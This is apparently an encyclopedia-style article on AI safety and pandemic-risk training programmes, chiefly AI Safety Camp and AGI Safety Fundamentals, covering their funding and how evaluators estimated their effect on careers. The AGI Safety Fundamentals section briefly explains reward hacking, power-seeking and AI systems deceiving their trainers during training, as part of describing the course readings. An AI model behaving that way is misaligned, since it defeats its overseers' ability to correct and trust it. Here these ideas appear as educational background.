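# Training programmes in AI safety and pandemic risk in the early 2020s, and their effect on careers

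## How people entered AI safety and pandemic-risk work before 2021

Training programmes in AI safety and pandemic risk are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people, mostly students and recent graduates, to help prevent pandemics or disasters caused by advanced artificial intelligence. A small network of students, researchers and funders started most of the early programmes between 2018 and 2023. Most grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and which has its own local groups, funders and online forum. Nobody has established how many alumni would have ended up in the same jobs without the programmes.

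### Two fields and one worry

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Alignment is the part concerned with making systems pursue the goals people intend. The field began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most kinds of thinking, as a possible threat to human survival. According to the short history in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a technical agenda came next. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) named five problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. These included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system that does more than people can check.

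Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks. It was an older and larger profession than AI safety, with its own institutes and government posts. The people who built the training programmes cared mainly about natural or engineered pandemics that could kill a large part of humanity.

AI safety and pandemic work were linked by a concern with existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people in EA also held to longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations matter a great deal, which made threats to humanity's survival more important than most other problems. Funders set their priorities accordingly. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* listed its longtermist grants under advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the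 growth of the EA community itself. Linch (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, gave a smaller fund's priorities as "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics". A summer fellowship in Cambridge, described in Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023), also treated extreme climate change as an existential risk. Virologists and machine-learning engineers share almost no training, so grouping the fields probably helped recruitment and fundraising more than teaching.

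### The way in around 2020

Around 2020 there was no standard course in AI safety. The usual advice to newcomers was to read the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical work, and to talk to researchers. The posts were in no particular order, and beginners had no good way to tell a classic argument from a half-formed one. Talking to researchers suited people confident enough to ask strangers basic questions, and it took up the researchers' time. A reading group in Cambridge kept losing newcomers for similar reasons, and its organisers' solution grew into the first structured course, AGI Safety Fundamentals.

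AI safety had no conference of its own. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes the field as a "nascent research community" whose members met in workshops at the big machine-learning conferences.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community from outside, through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student whose path they describe as close to a very real one. The student studies computer science at an American university, joins a student organisation, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job at a tech company building large language models and reads safety papers in their spare time. They mention no formal training in AI safety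 at any point on this path.

Real cases were similar but less orderly. In a March 2026 essay, Asya Bergal, who works on the team that funds training at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), published short career histories of people whose work she rates highly. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning as preparation. He started safety research only in 2022, on the side, seven years after he got the book. Another, Max, decided in high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime, but did not know that anyone was working on making it go well.

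Jobs were also scarce, and the field was too small to have much room for beginners. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in EA, only a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, compared with more than a thousand by 2025. Ryan Kidd, who now helps lead the research programme MATS, came to AI through climate activism, then nuclear-winter modelling and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and then applied unsuccessfully to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

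Bergal chose these people because they succeeded, so her stories show which routes existed but not how many people read the same books and went into other work. The stories also all end in AI work or in recruiting for it, so they don't show how people entered biosecurity.

### University groups as a recruiting ground

People who were privately interested in these fields most often met others who shared that interest through student EA groups. The groups handed out books, ran discussion groups and dinners, and sent members to retreats and conferences. At Harvard, a first-year student whom Bergal calls Gabe received a copy of *The Precipice* on arrival. The university had no formal AI safety group at the time, but seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and he joined them. He later directed the Harvard AI safety group and went to work at OpenAI. Catherine,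 another of Bergal's subjects, found 80,000 Hours while searching online for career advice, then made friends in the Oxford group who were already keen on AI safety and argued about it with them at length. One member of the group told Catherine to apply for the Cambridge summer fellowship.

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had most increased the good they expected to do. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reported that university groups received roughly 65 to 75% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups of any kind, and that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55%. The funder had invited mostly people whom its staff and advisers knew or knew of, which may well have favoured those four universities. On a question that also let people credit particular individuals, groups and discussion platforms received only about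 10% of the credit, while conversations and other direct contact with individuals received about 30%. The two are hard to separate, since the conversations often happen in groups.

Recruiting through friends can make a field insular. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports complaints from several scholars that the field's ties to EA and longtermism made it ideologically uniform and shut out people who were not already insiders. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study by Ahmed and colleagues in raising a related concern, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Neither criticism shows that the recruits were poor researchers, but both fit the career histories above, in which the decisive step was often an invitation from someone the person already knew.

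### The pipeline as organisers pictured it

Organisers came to describe entry into the field as a talent pipeline, a sequence of steps from first interest to a job. People hear about the problem from a book, a friend or a student group, then learn the main arguments in a structured course. Those who want to do technical research learn to build and train neural networks, try a project under an experienced researcher, called a mentor, and then look for a job. Those going into policy mostly skip the coding stage. 80,000 Hours suggests that aspiring policy specialists study economics or political science, meet people by volunteering on campaigns, and apply for a fellowship.

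Before 2021 the two ends of this sequence existed and the middle was mostly missing. The new programmes went into the gap.

| Programme | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | A first try at research, in volunteer teams |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Structured course of readings and weekly discussion |
| Summer fellowships at Stanford, Cambridge and in Switzerland | First research project with a mentor |
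| MLAB, REMIX and ARENA | Technical skills, in intensive bootcamps |
| MATS | Mentored alignment research, one step short of a job |
| AI policy and governance fellowships | Supervised policy research or a placement, leading to a job |
| Pandemic-risk courses and fellowships | Structured course and first project, for biosecurity |

People did not enter the field through a fixed series of steps. Max, who had thought nobody was working on AI safety, met a researcher at a retreat who offered him a place as a teaching assistant at a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material himself. He expected to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship, and someone he met through the internship later offered him a job.

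### Who paid

Most of these programmes charged participants nothing, and many paid them, so they depended on a few donors. The largest, Open Philanthropy, spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and could fund most of a programme by itself. By June 2022 it had given nearly $750,000 for the Cambridge summer fellowship, according to the EA Forum's entry on the organisers. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made smaller grants, often to one person for some months of study or research. One such grant funded Hobbhahn's first safety research in 2022. Much of the LTFF's own money came from Open Philanthropy, so a programme funded by both had less independent support than it might seem. Most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

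For most of 2022 there was a fourth funder, the Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in February, and it aimed to spend up to $1 billion by December (Howcroft, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Reuters, 2023). FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's team resigned on 10 November in an open letter (*Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, Fortune, 2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in the letter that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

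Some recipients lost money they were counting on, and Howcroft found a Cambridge student who dropped out when a grant fell through. Others had received their money but were afraid to spend it, because the administrators in a bankruptcy can demand recent payments back. The organisers of AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 for that reason, and in June 2023 they also froze a year's pay for three staff. Their operations coordinator left, and the remaining two ran the next camp as volunteers. They had asked Open Philanthropy early in 2023 to replace the FTX money, but it declined. The organisers partly blamed FTX, but also admitted that they had spent little time explaining their views to funders.

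The surviving funders now faced everyone's applications at once. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for about a month while its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made over the previous 18 months, together with some from the FTX funders, and asked which they would still make. In January 2023 it announced that about 40% of its own longtermist grantmaking, by dollars, would clearly have passed the new bar. Including conditional cases raised the share to about 70%, and 55% was a reasonable single figure. Open Philanthropy raised its bar partly because of FTX, but also because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen and the number of people asking for money kept growing. It still expected its total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise, but applicants faced more competition for roughly the same amount of money.

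The LTFF was shorter of money, and it mattered more to individuals trying to change career. Bergal (2023), in *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations*, counted 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, while the fund raised its bar for grants. The fund also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared the bar (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). One person who applied that April complained of emailing twice over four months and hearing nothing, and received an apology for the delay. By September the fund was $450,000 a month short, given the money then committed to it, according to one of its managers cited in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. Within weeks, after a public appeal, the fund raised about $1.1 million, which matching money from Open Philanthropy increased to $3.3 million. Linch and calebp (2023)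 added an update to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* saying that the worst of the shortage was over for the next six months or so.

Training continued after the collapse. The Cambridge fellowship brought 31 people to the city in the summer of 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy, according to Trinity College Cambridge. The collapse did the most damage to projects that didn't already have a large donor, and it left the field more dependent on a single one.

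That donor has since grown a good deal. Bergal's capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers on AI, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Capacity-building, or field-building, means increasing the number and skill of people in a field rather than doing its research. The team covers global catastrophes in general, but Bergal writes that it now works mostly on AI. MATS, BlueDot Impact (the organisation that AGI Safety Fundamentals became) and 80,000 Hours are among its biggest grantees. Much of the enthusiasm for training programmes therefore comes from people who fund them, run them or take money from the same source.

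### Counting who would have come anyway

Suppose 100 people finish a course and 40 of them go on to work in the field, but 30 of those 40 would have done so anyway. The course's counterfactual effect, the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme, is 10 additional people in the field. Its conversion rate, the share of participants who enter the field because of the programme, is therefore 10%.

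A programme may have 40 alumni working in the field, 30 of whom would have entered it anyway. An organiser can find the 40 by looking up alumni on LinkedIn, but can only estimate the 30. If that estimate rises to 35, the conversion rate halves, even though the alumni records haven't changed. 80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. It reasons that if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, that equals nearly 100 whole careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it.

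A simple count of entrants also misses people who arrive sooner than they would have. One grantmaker whom Bergal quotes counts as zero under the definition above. They credit a policy fellowship and a career grant with making them useful much faster, but add, "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless."

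## AI Safety Camp and its volunteer research teams

AI Safety Camp gives people a first try at research on the risks of AI. They apply to a project and, if its research lead picks them, join a small team that works online for about three months, usually alongside a job or a degree. The camp has no lectures, and each team finishes by presenting its results and writing them up, often as a paper or a forum post. Since the camp began in 2018, volunteers have done much of the work, and at times the organisers have been volunteers too.

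### How a project gets its team

AI Safety Camp recruits research leads before team members. Under the timetable in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), leads propose projects in September, and the organisers spend October giving feedback on the proposals. This feedback work limits how many projects they can take. In November the camp publishes the accepted projects and opens applications for team members. Leads interview applicants and choose their own teams in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April.

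For its 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp wanted project leads to have some research experience, such as a year of a doctorate or an earlier AI safety programme, and to spend at least ten hours a week on the project. Because leads don't have to be established scientists, the camp can host many more projects than a programme that depends on a few well-known mentors, but some leads are learning to run a project while their teams are learning to do research. The organisers' main safeguard is that they must approve each lead's written plan before anyone joins the team.

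Marcel Mir joined the ninth camp just after finishing a law degree with a thesis on the EU's AI Act. Mir's team designed a simple technical method for AI developers to disclose their training data, as the Act requires for copyright purposes, and Mir checked whether it complied with European law. The team submitted the idea to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. Mir called the camp a "gate into AI governance" in a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for its 11th edition. At the time, Mir was about to move to Brussels for a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

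### From a hostel in Gran Canaria to video calls

AI Safety Camp began because Linda Linsefors, a physicist who had been studying AI safety online for about a year, wanted company. At an EA conference in London in November 2017, Linsefors talked to people about renting a place and inviting others to try researching together. Tom McGrath, a doctoral student in mathematics, overheard and joined in. Linsefors then met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of EA Netherlands, while couchsurfing. The other organisers joined through a Facebook group.

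Their February 2018 proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp, as they then called it, was designed around the shortage of experts with time to train anyone. Advisers would spend a few hours helping to shape each project and a few more commenting on the draft paper, and participants would do everything in between. The founders admitted that such a short format would favour extending other people's papers over finding new approaches. They accepted this because their aim was at least partly to produce researchers who could take bigger risks later.

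The organisers of AI Safety Camp planned a small pilot for April in a 12-person holiday apartment on Gran Canaria. Thirty-two people applied, so they booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp three months early. Ellen and Linsefors wrote that June that the camp accepted 25 people, of whom 21 could come. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together on the island for ten days. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 a head. Most of the organisers were too exhausted to run another soon. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety. Many of the rest were already junior researchers or had made up their minds beforehand. Two out of 21 is just under 10%, close to the rate a much larger assessment found six years later.

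The second camp, in Prague that October, kept the same format. The third took place in a Spanish hotel while Ellen was burned out, and the fourth moved online in a hurry because of COVID. Ellen considers those two the weakest so far. The camp has mostly stayed online since, which saves the cost of flights and venues and lets people join without leaving their jobs.

It also let the camp grow. The fourth camp had 32 participants, not counting research leads, and the ninth, run by two people in early 2024, had 130 on 26 projects. When the ninth camp closed, the organisers counted 159 participants, probably because they included the leads. The tenth camp drew 405 applications for 32 projects.

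### Arb Research's assessment

The organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to find out what the camp achieved. In their January 2024 report, Holton and Yagudin mainly counted people who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so otherwise. They reasoned that a field's output depends on how many researchers it has, how hard and how well they work, and how sensibly they divide up the projects. A short camp might add a researcher to the field, but it probably can't change anyone's effort or skill for long.

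They used a survey of participants from every camp, which 24 people answered, about 10% of the total. They also researched the careers of 101 people from camps 4 to 6. They chose those camps because all three were virtual and enough time had passed for careers to develop.

Among the 101 people, they found 21 (20.8%) who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project itself or anything that followed from it. Treating 20.8% as the conversion rate assumes that none of the 21 would have published without the camp, which is optimistic. So they removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people (7.9% of the group) who plausibly changed course because of the camp.

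Four of the survey's 24 respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so Holton and Yagudin also calculated a worst case. If the camp was pivotal for none of the non-respondents, the rate is 4 out of 249 participants, or 1.6%. Their final estimate was 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

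The organisers proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on roughly 100 participants. At the rates Arb chose, 100 participants yield five to ten new researchers, so the cost per new researcher is the annual budget divided by five to ten.

| Yearly budget | Cost per new researcher at 5% | Cost per new researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

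Arb's main estimate was the middle range, $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. It is also the most believable, because it assumes that a cheap camp turns a smaller share of its participants into researchers than an expensive one does. A cost of $6,000 would require a camp with a minimal budget to do this as well as a well-funded one. The organisers' minimal budget paid two organisers for four months and left nothing for stipends or for helping teams once their projects had started.

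Holton had expected nearly all participants to be heading into AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to have entered the field because of the camp. Arb considered Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, typical of this group. Of 20 survey respondents, 14 had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of these thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. The median respondent had since been in touch with five people from the camp.

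### How well the estimate holds up

Arb was not neutral, because its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp. Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft. Leech, a co-founder of Arb, is also one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal. The 16.7% is based on four such answers, including his, though the report gives the number as five in another place. The organisers replied that they had asked for an honest evaluation, partly to test their own beliefs, and had tried not to influence it. Ellen still advised readers to treat the evaluation with some scepticism.

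The 7.9% figure does not depend on the survey, but it counts only eight people, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 4 to 15%. A more serious problem is that Arb had no comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, and many are at an age when researchers first publish, so some would have gone from no papers to one without any camp. Excluding people with research experience doesn't solve this, since a beginner can be just as determined to enter the field as a doctoral student. Rejected applicants would make a natural comparison group, though the first camp rejected only about a fifth of its applicants, a far smaller share than MATS rejects now.

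Publication is a weak proxy for a career. The first count included papers on AI in general, so a student who later published ordinary machine-learning work would be counted. A policy career like Mir's might never produce an academic paper. Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, and it assumed that the camp harmed neither participants nor the field.

If the survey's pessimistic rate of 1.6% is right, each new researcher costs between about $37,000 and $187,000. That rate assumes that none of the 225 non-respondents changed course, which few people would believe, so it is more a lower bound than an estimate. Still, the camp's apparently low cost per researcher depends heavily on one judgement about eight careers. A reader also asked how the camp compared with other programmes in quality-adjusted researcher-years. Arb's first answer was 333 per million dollars, but this fell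 to about 75 after a correction for discounting and for the lower weight given to engineers.

Arb's figure also excludes any benefit from people entering AI safety sooner than they otherwise would have. JJ Hepburn, who attended the third camp and helped organise the fourth, thinks the camp led to full-time work in the field at least 18 months sooner. Ariel Gil, whose project at the eighth camp became an organisation called AI Standards Lab, guesses the difference was a year or more. Lucius Bushnaq, whom Arb rated the most impactful of the survey's converts, says that without the sixth camp the move would have come at least a year later and might not have happened. All three were writing on a page that asked for donations to the camp, so they are not a random sample.

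The organisers prefer to cite what alumni did next. AI Safety Camp lists 43 jobs in AI safety and ten organisations that alumni founded, including Apollo Research. The organisers did not try to subtract what would have happened without the camp. The list also includes a job at OpenAI, although they consider positions there harmful on balance. They count $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp. About two thirds of that went to two projects, including $305,000 for Ellen's own attempt to prove that AGI cannot be controlled.

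### Pushing people into the field and pulling them in

To judge whether $12,000 to $30,000 was a good price, Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with other ways of getting a researcher, which they divided into push and pull. Push methods, such as AI Safety Camp and MATS, help people through a career stage by teaching them, paying them while they learn or helping with applications. Pull methods offer money, usually as a salary or a prize, to people who have already completed the stage, which gives others a reason to complete it. One example is a laboratory advertising a well-paid safety job.

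Pulling people into AI safety by paying them to do research is expensive. Holton and Yagudin estimate that an AI safety researcher's yearly pay ranges from $60,000 for a junior person working independently to $300,000 in base salary, excluding shares, at a private organisation. LTFF grants to working researchers came to about $80,000 a year. The fund's training grants, which push people into the field, cost $53,000 a year. Even if every training grant produced a researcher who would otherwise have done something else, the camp would cost the same or less per additional researcher.

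Unlike a salary, the camp does not pay for a year of research. Someone who leaves it keen to work on AI safety still needs an income. If a university or company provides one, the donor who paid for the camp gets the research at no further cost, as Arb noted. If the new researcher asks the same donor for a grant, the donor has to pay twice, and someone else's project may go unfunded. Arb guessed that adding researchers was still the better use of money, but accepted that this would not hold if the field was short of funding rather than people.

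Ryan Kidd of MATS called the comparison a false equivalence, because a field can't have good independent researchers without first training them. Kidd thought mentorship was scarcer than money or willing people, and that Arb had ignored one of the camp's better effects, preparing some alumni to lead projects. Kidd added that many MATS participants had left highly paid industry jobs for a modest stipend, so the work itself can attract people. Arb agreed that programmes at different stages support each other and that their costs per researcher aren't directly comparable.

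Linsefors objected to the idea of a pipeline in which the camp is one stage. Participants come from all kinds of backgrounds, including established academics and software engineers with full-time jobs, and one person who had led a project returned the next year as an ordinary team member. This is a fair description of the camp, but it doesn't help a donor choose between programmes.

### The dispute over funding

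By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, the camp had received $600,000 from its three main institutional funders, including $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund. With the FTX money frozen, Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth camp without pay. In early 2024, while 130 people were working on projects, they announced that there would be no tenth camp without funding. By then, their appeal had raised €5,000 from one private donor and $7,000 in pledges from five others on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The pledges would lapse unless the appeal raised another $21,000.

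Manifund's staff extended the deadline by two weeks, and the campaign ended with $65,500, enough to pay two people to run one more camp.

Many alumni were baffled that an established programme with so many grateful participants had to appeal for money. The clearest explanation came from an evaluator at the LTFF, who had been happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps but recommended against funding a later one. The evaluator found only a small fraction of the planned projects exciting and thought the people leading them were markedly weaker than in previous years. Arb's estimate is based on camps from the start of the decade, and the programme has since come to rely much more heavily on its research leads, so good results from the sixth camp are limited evidence about the tenth.

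Linsefors answered that this was one person's opinion, and that most people in AI safety are unexcited by most of what the others are doing. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so any funder will see many projects they wouldn't have chosen, and these will make up most of the list. Linsefors added that the fund changed its mind around the time AI safety funding collapsed after FTX, and that even a mediocre project probably teaches a newcomer more than working alone. Critics also noticed that few of the papers on the camp's list were recent. The organisers replied that they did not push teams towards selective journals or conferences, and that many alumni had plenty of publications not on the list. They named one such person but did not say how many there were.

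Some of the camp's supporters shared part of the worry. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, gave money but wanted the organisers to filter projects more, arguing that newcomers are least able to tell a promising direction from a poor one. Linsefors said the camp already required every project to explain how it could reduce the risk. Leong's argument seems stronger, because letting adults decide for themselves works best when they know the field, and the camp is for people who mostly don't know it yet.

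Ellen coordinates projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. Austin Chen, another donor, gave a small sum and hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked that agenda. Ellen replied that the camp hosted about five such projects a year and roughly five times as many other projects.

### Where the camp stands in 2026

Linsefors has stopped organising, citing tiredness with running the same event rather than any fault in the camp. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, now handles the research projects. For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp sought $40,000 to run 25 projects, or $300,000 to run 40 and pay stipends. The edition ran from January to April 2026. AI Safety Camp accepted 19 of 31 research proposals for it, and the number of projects on stopping or pausing AI doubled to ten. Donors earmarked $15,000 of the first $20,000 they gave in that winter's campaign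 for the stop and pause projects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations up to $110,000, the closest the camp has come to steady institutional backing since FTX. The camp still has to raise money for each edition. In January 2026, Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* asked for at least $20,000 on Manifund and had raised nothing there with 41 days left. Basic costs for the 12th edition came to $126,000, including organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The organisers plan to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously before accepting it, which is close to what Leong had asked for.

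## AGI Safety Fundamentals, the seminar course that became BlueDot Impact

AGI Safety Fundamentals was an online seminar course on the risks of advanced AI. Participants spent about two hours a week reading papers and blog posts, then met by video in groups of about five with a facilitator, who led the discussion but did not lecture. EA Cambridge, the city's effective altruism group, ran the first rounds in 2021. The organisers founded BlueDot Impact the following year to run courses full time. By November 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken one, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

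AGI Safety Fundamentals required less of newcomers than AI Safety Camp, which puts them straight onto a research project, and could therefore admit many more. It did not teach programming or machine learning, so participants who lacked those skills and wanted to do technical research afterwards had to learn them elsewhere.

### A reading group that kept losing people

In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, talked to Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge about the local AI safety discussion group, which Jamie Bernardi ran. Its members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. The group was the only regular AI safety activity in the city, so it attracted both beginners and people who had been reading about alignment for years. It was unclear whether newcomers needed to know any machine learning. Many of them got lost and stopped coming, while the experienced members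 kept explaining the same ideas to the next newcomers.

Ngo offered to compile a curriculum that would introduce the field in a sensible order. He wrote little of it from scratch, which probably explains why he finished it. The founder of RAISE, an earlier AI safety course that had failed, later asked why Ngo's was succeeding. More money and more senior staff seemed less important than Ngo's use of existing readings, since RAISE had tried to write its own. Ngo answered that he hadn't had time to write much and had been thinking about what would have helped his past self.

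EA Cambridge tested the curriculum from January to March 2021 on ten leaders of local AI safety groups around the world. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, each led five of them for seven weeks. The trial also trained the ten to lead groups themselves. Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and in late May EA Cambridge opened applications to anyone.

Erwan expected about 50 applications. The organisers' report on the round gives the number received as 268 in one place and 258 in another, and Bernardi later remembered 230. Lockdowns may have increased applications, since many people were stuck at home and looking for something to do online. EA Cambridge accepted 168 people, or about 63 to 65% of applicants based on the report's two figures.

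### The summer 2021 round

Erwan and his helpers ranked the 168 participants by career stage and by how much they seemed to know about AI safety and machine learning. They divided the ranking into blocks of 15 and assigned three similarly experienced facilitators to each block. A scheduling program then looked for three weekly times that would each suit five of the participants and a facilitator. The online calendar that fed the program showed people in India only one hour of each day, so Erwan entered their availability by hand.

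There were 28 facilitators, five of whom led two groups. The organisers classed 11 as computer science undergraduates and 13 as people with machine-learning skills but no doctorate. Only four had a doctorate or professional standing in machine learning. The 15 who filled in a feedback form had read, on average, 68% of the core readings before the course began. Relying on less experienced facilitators let the course grow without needing scarce senior researchers to lead its groups, but it also left some participants with nobody in their group who could settle a technical question.

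The round began in mid-July with an introductory talk by Ngo on machine learning. For the next seven weeks, each group met for 90 minutes a week. Groups interested in policy replaced the last three weeks of technical readings with a short governance syllabus. Talks by five researchers drew about 30 people each, and two online socials drew about ten. Participants could then spend four more weeks on their own project, for a suggested total of ten hours.

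About 120 people, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. A few groups gradually lost all their members, especially where people lived in very different time zones and had to keep rescheduling. Bernardi has since put the courses' completion rate at 75 to 80%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. This comparison somewhat favours the seminars, because anyone can usually enrol in an open course, while EA Cambridge chose its participants. Still, participants had a good reason to do the reading because four other people expected them at the discussion, and many said they valued this.

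### What participants read

The first half of the course covered reasons to worry about AGI, and the second covered technical proposals for making it safe. Ngo kept revising the readings, and by late 2022 the course ran as follows.

| Week | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Basics of machine learning, taught by lecture and group exercises |
| 1 | What AGI is, and when it might arrive |
| 2 | How AI systems might acquire goals that nobody intended |
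| 3 | How such systems could cause a catastrophe, and types of solution |
| 4 | Training AI systems on human examples and feedback |
| 5 | Breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check |
| 6 | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks |
| 7 | Mathematical theories of agents, AI governance, and careers |
| 8 (four weeks later) | Project presentations |

Week 2 contained most of the argument for worrying. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the system so that it scores higher. The designers may write a function that rewards the wrong thing, which the course called reward misspecification or outer misalignment. Even a correct reward function does not solve the whole problem, because it shapes the system during training but the system doesn't use it while carrying out a task. If gathering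 resources usually led to a high score in training, the system may learn to pursue resources for their own sake, and continue when its designers would not want it to. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, or inner misalignment. Ngo compared it to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care about other things that used to go along with that.

Participants next read a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on why systems with very different goals might all seek power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. In week 3 they read about systems that behave well in training because they are deceiving the people who train them.

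Weeks 4 and 5 turned to solutions. One method is reward modelling, in which people judge a system's behaviour and their judgements determine its reward. This fails when the work is too long or difficult for a person to judge. One proposal in week 5 was to divide the work into smaller tasks. To summarise a book, for example, a model can summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, so that a person can check each step without reading the whole book. Another proposal was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right.

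Participants in the 2021 round often finished the course still confused about inner and outer alignment and the proposals covered in week 5. Teaching these topics was a large part of the course's purpose. Nobody tested what participants had learned, although Erwan listed a test among possible improvements.

Some participants also wanted more disagreement in the readings. One person from an early round noticed that Ngo had made optional the reading on whether AGI would have goals at all, and that the required readings for week 2 now assumed it would. Ngo agreed that the question mattered and replaced one of the required readings. The complaint came up again when Clifford, in *Thread*, asked for reflections on the course. One person who replied wanted more arguments against the classic case for AI risk. Another participant had hoped to read arguments on both sides, found few, and didn't change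 their mind much. This is a weakness in a course that was many people's first serious contact with the subject, because someone who finishes it unpersuaded has learned a lot about the field's proposals but little about whether their doubts are reasonable.

Bernardi recalled two objections from people already in the field. Some thought that serious newcomers could work through the original papers alone, as they themselves had done. Bernardi granted that people willing to do this would probably make good researchers, but thought that it wasted their time and that they might miss the most important papers. Others feared that talking about AGI would inspire people to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a small course could add little to the public's interest in AGI. Bernardi acknowledged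 that neither answer fully deals with the worry. Someone who sincerely intends to make AI systems safer can still take a job making them more powerful.

### What 83 feedback forms can tell

By mid-November 2021, 83 of the 168 participants had filled in a feedback form. On average, they gave 8.5 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the course to an interested friend. They rated their facilitators 8.4 and the readings 7.5, but the written exercises only 5.7, mainly because facilitators seldom brought them up.

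The organisers' main evidence on careers was that participants' average reported likelihood of pursuing AI safety rose from 57.5% to 68.0%, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. Participants gave both numbers on the same form after the course. The organisers preferred this to using the original applications because applicants might exaggerate their commitment to get in. But people who enjoyed the course may also remember being less committed beforehand than they were. About half the participants did not answer. If the course did not change the plans of those who didn't answer, the average gain across all participants was about 5 points.

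The starting figure matters more than the gain, because the course had mostly attracted people who were already likely to go into AI safety. Looking back, respondents thought that before the first session they had been more likely than not to enter the field.

Respondents also said the course was two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with their time. That number is hard to interpret, and their comments are more informative. One had planned to leave a job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and found that a weekly appointment made it easier to start preparing. Another expected to have read most of the material eventually, but got to it months or years sooner. A third had been considering the field for five years and decided against it. That decision may have saved the person years, but it would not show up in a count of people who entered the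 field.

### 342 people, two years on

The next round, in early 2022, was about twice the size. It drew 450 applications, and EA Cambridge offered places to 342 people at a cost of £440 per student. Two years later the organisers, by then at BlueDot Impact, tried to find out what those people had gone on to do.

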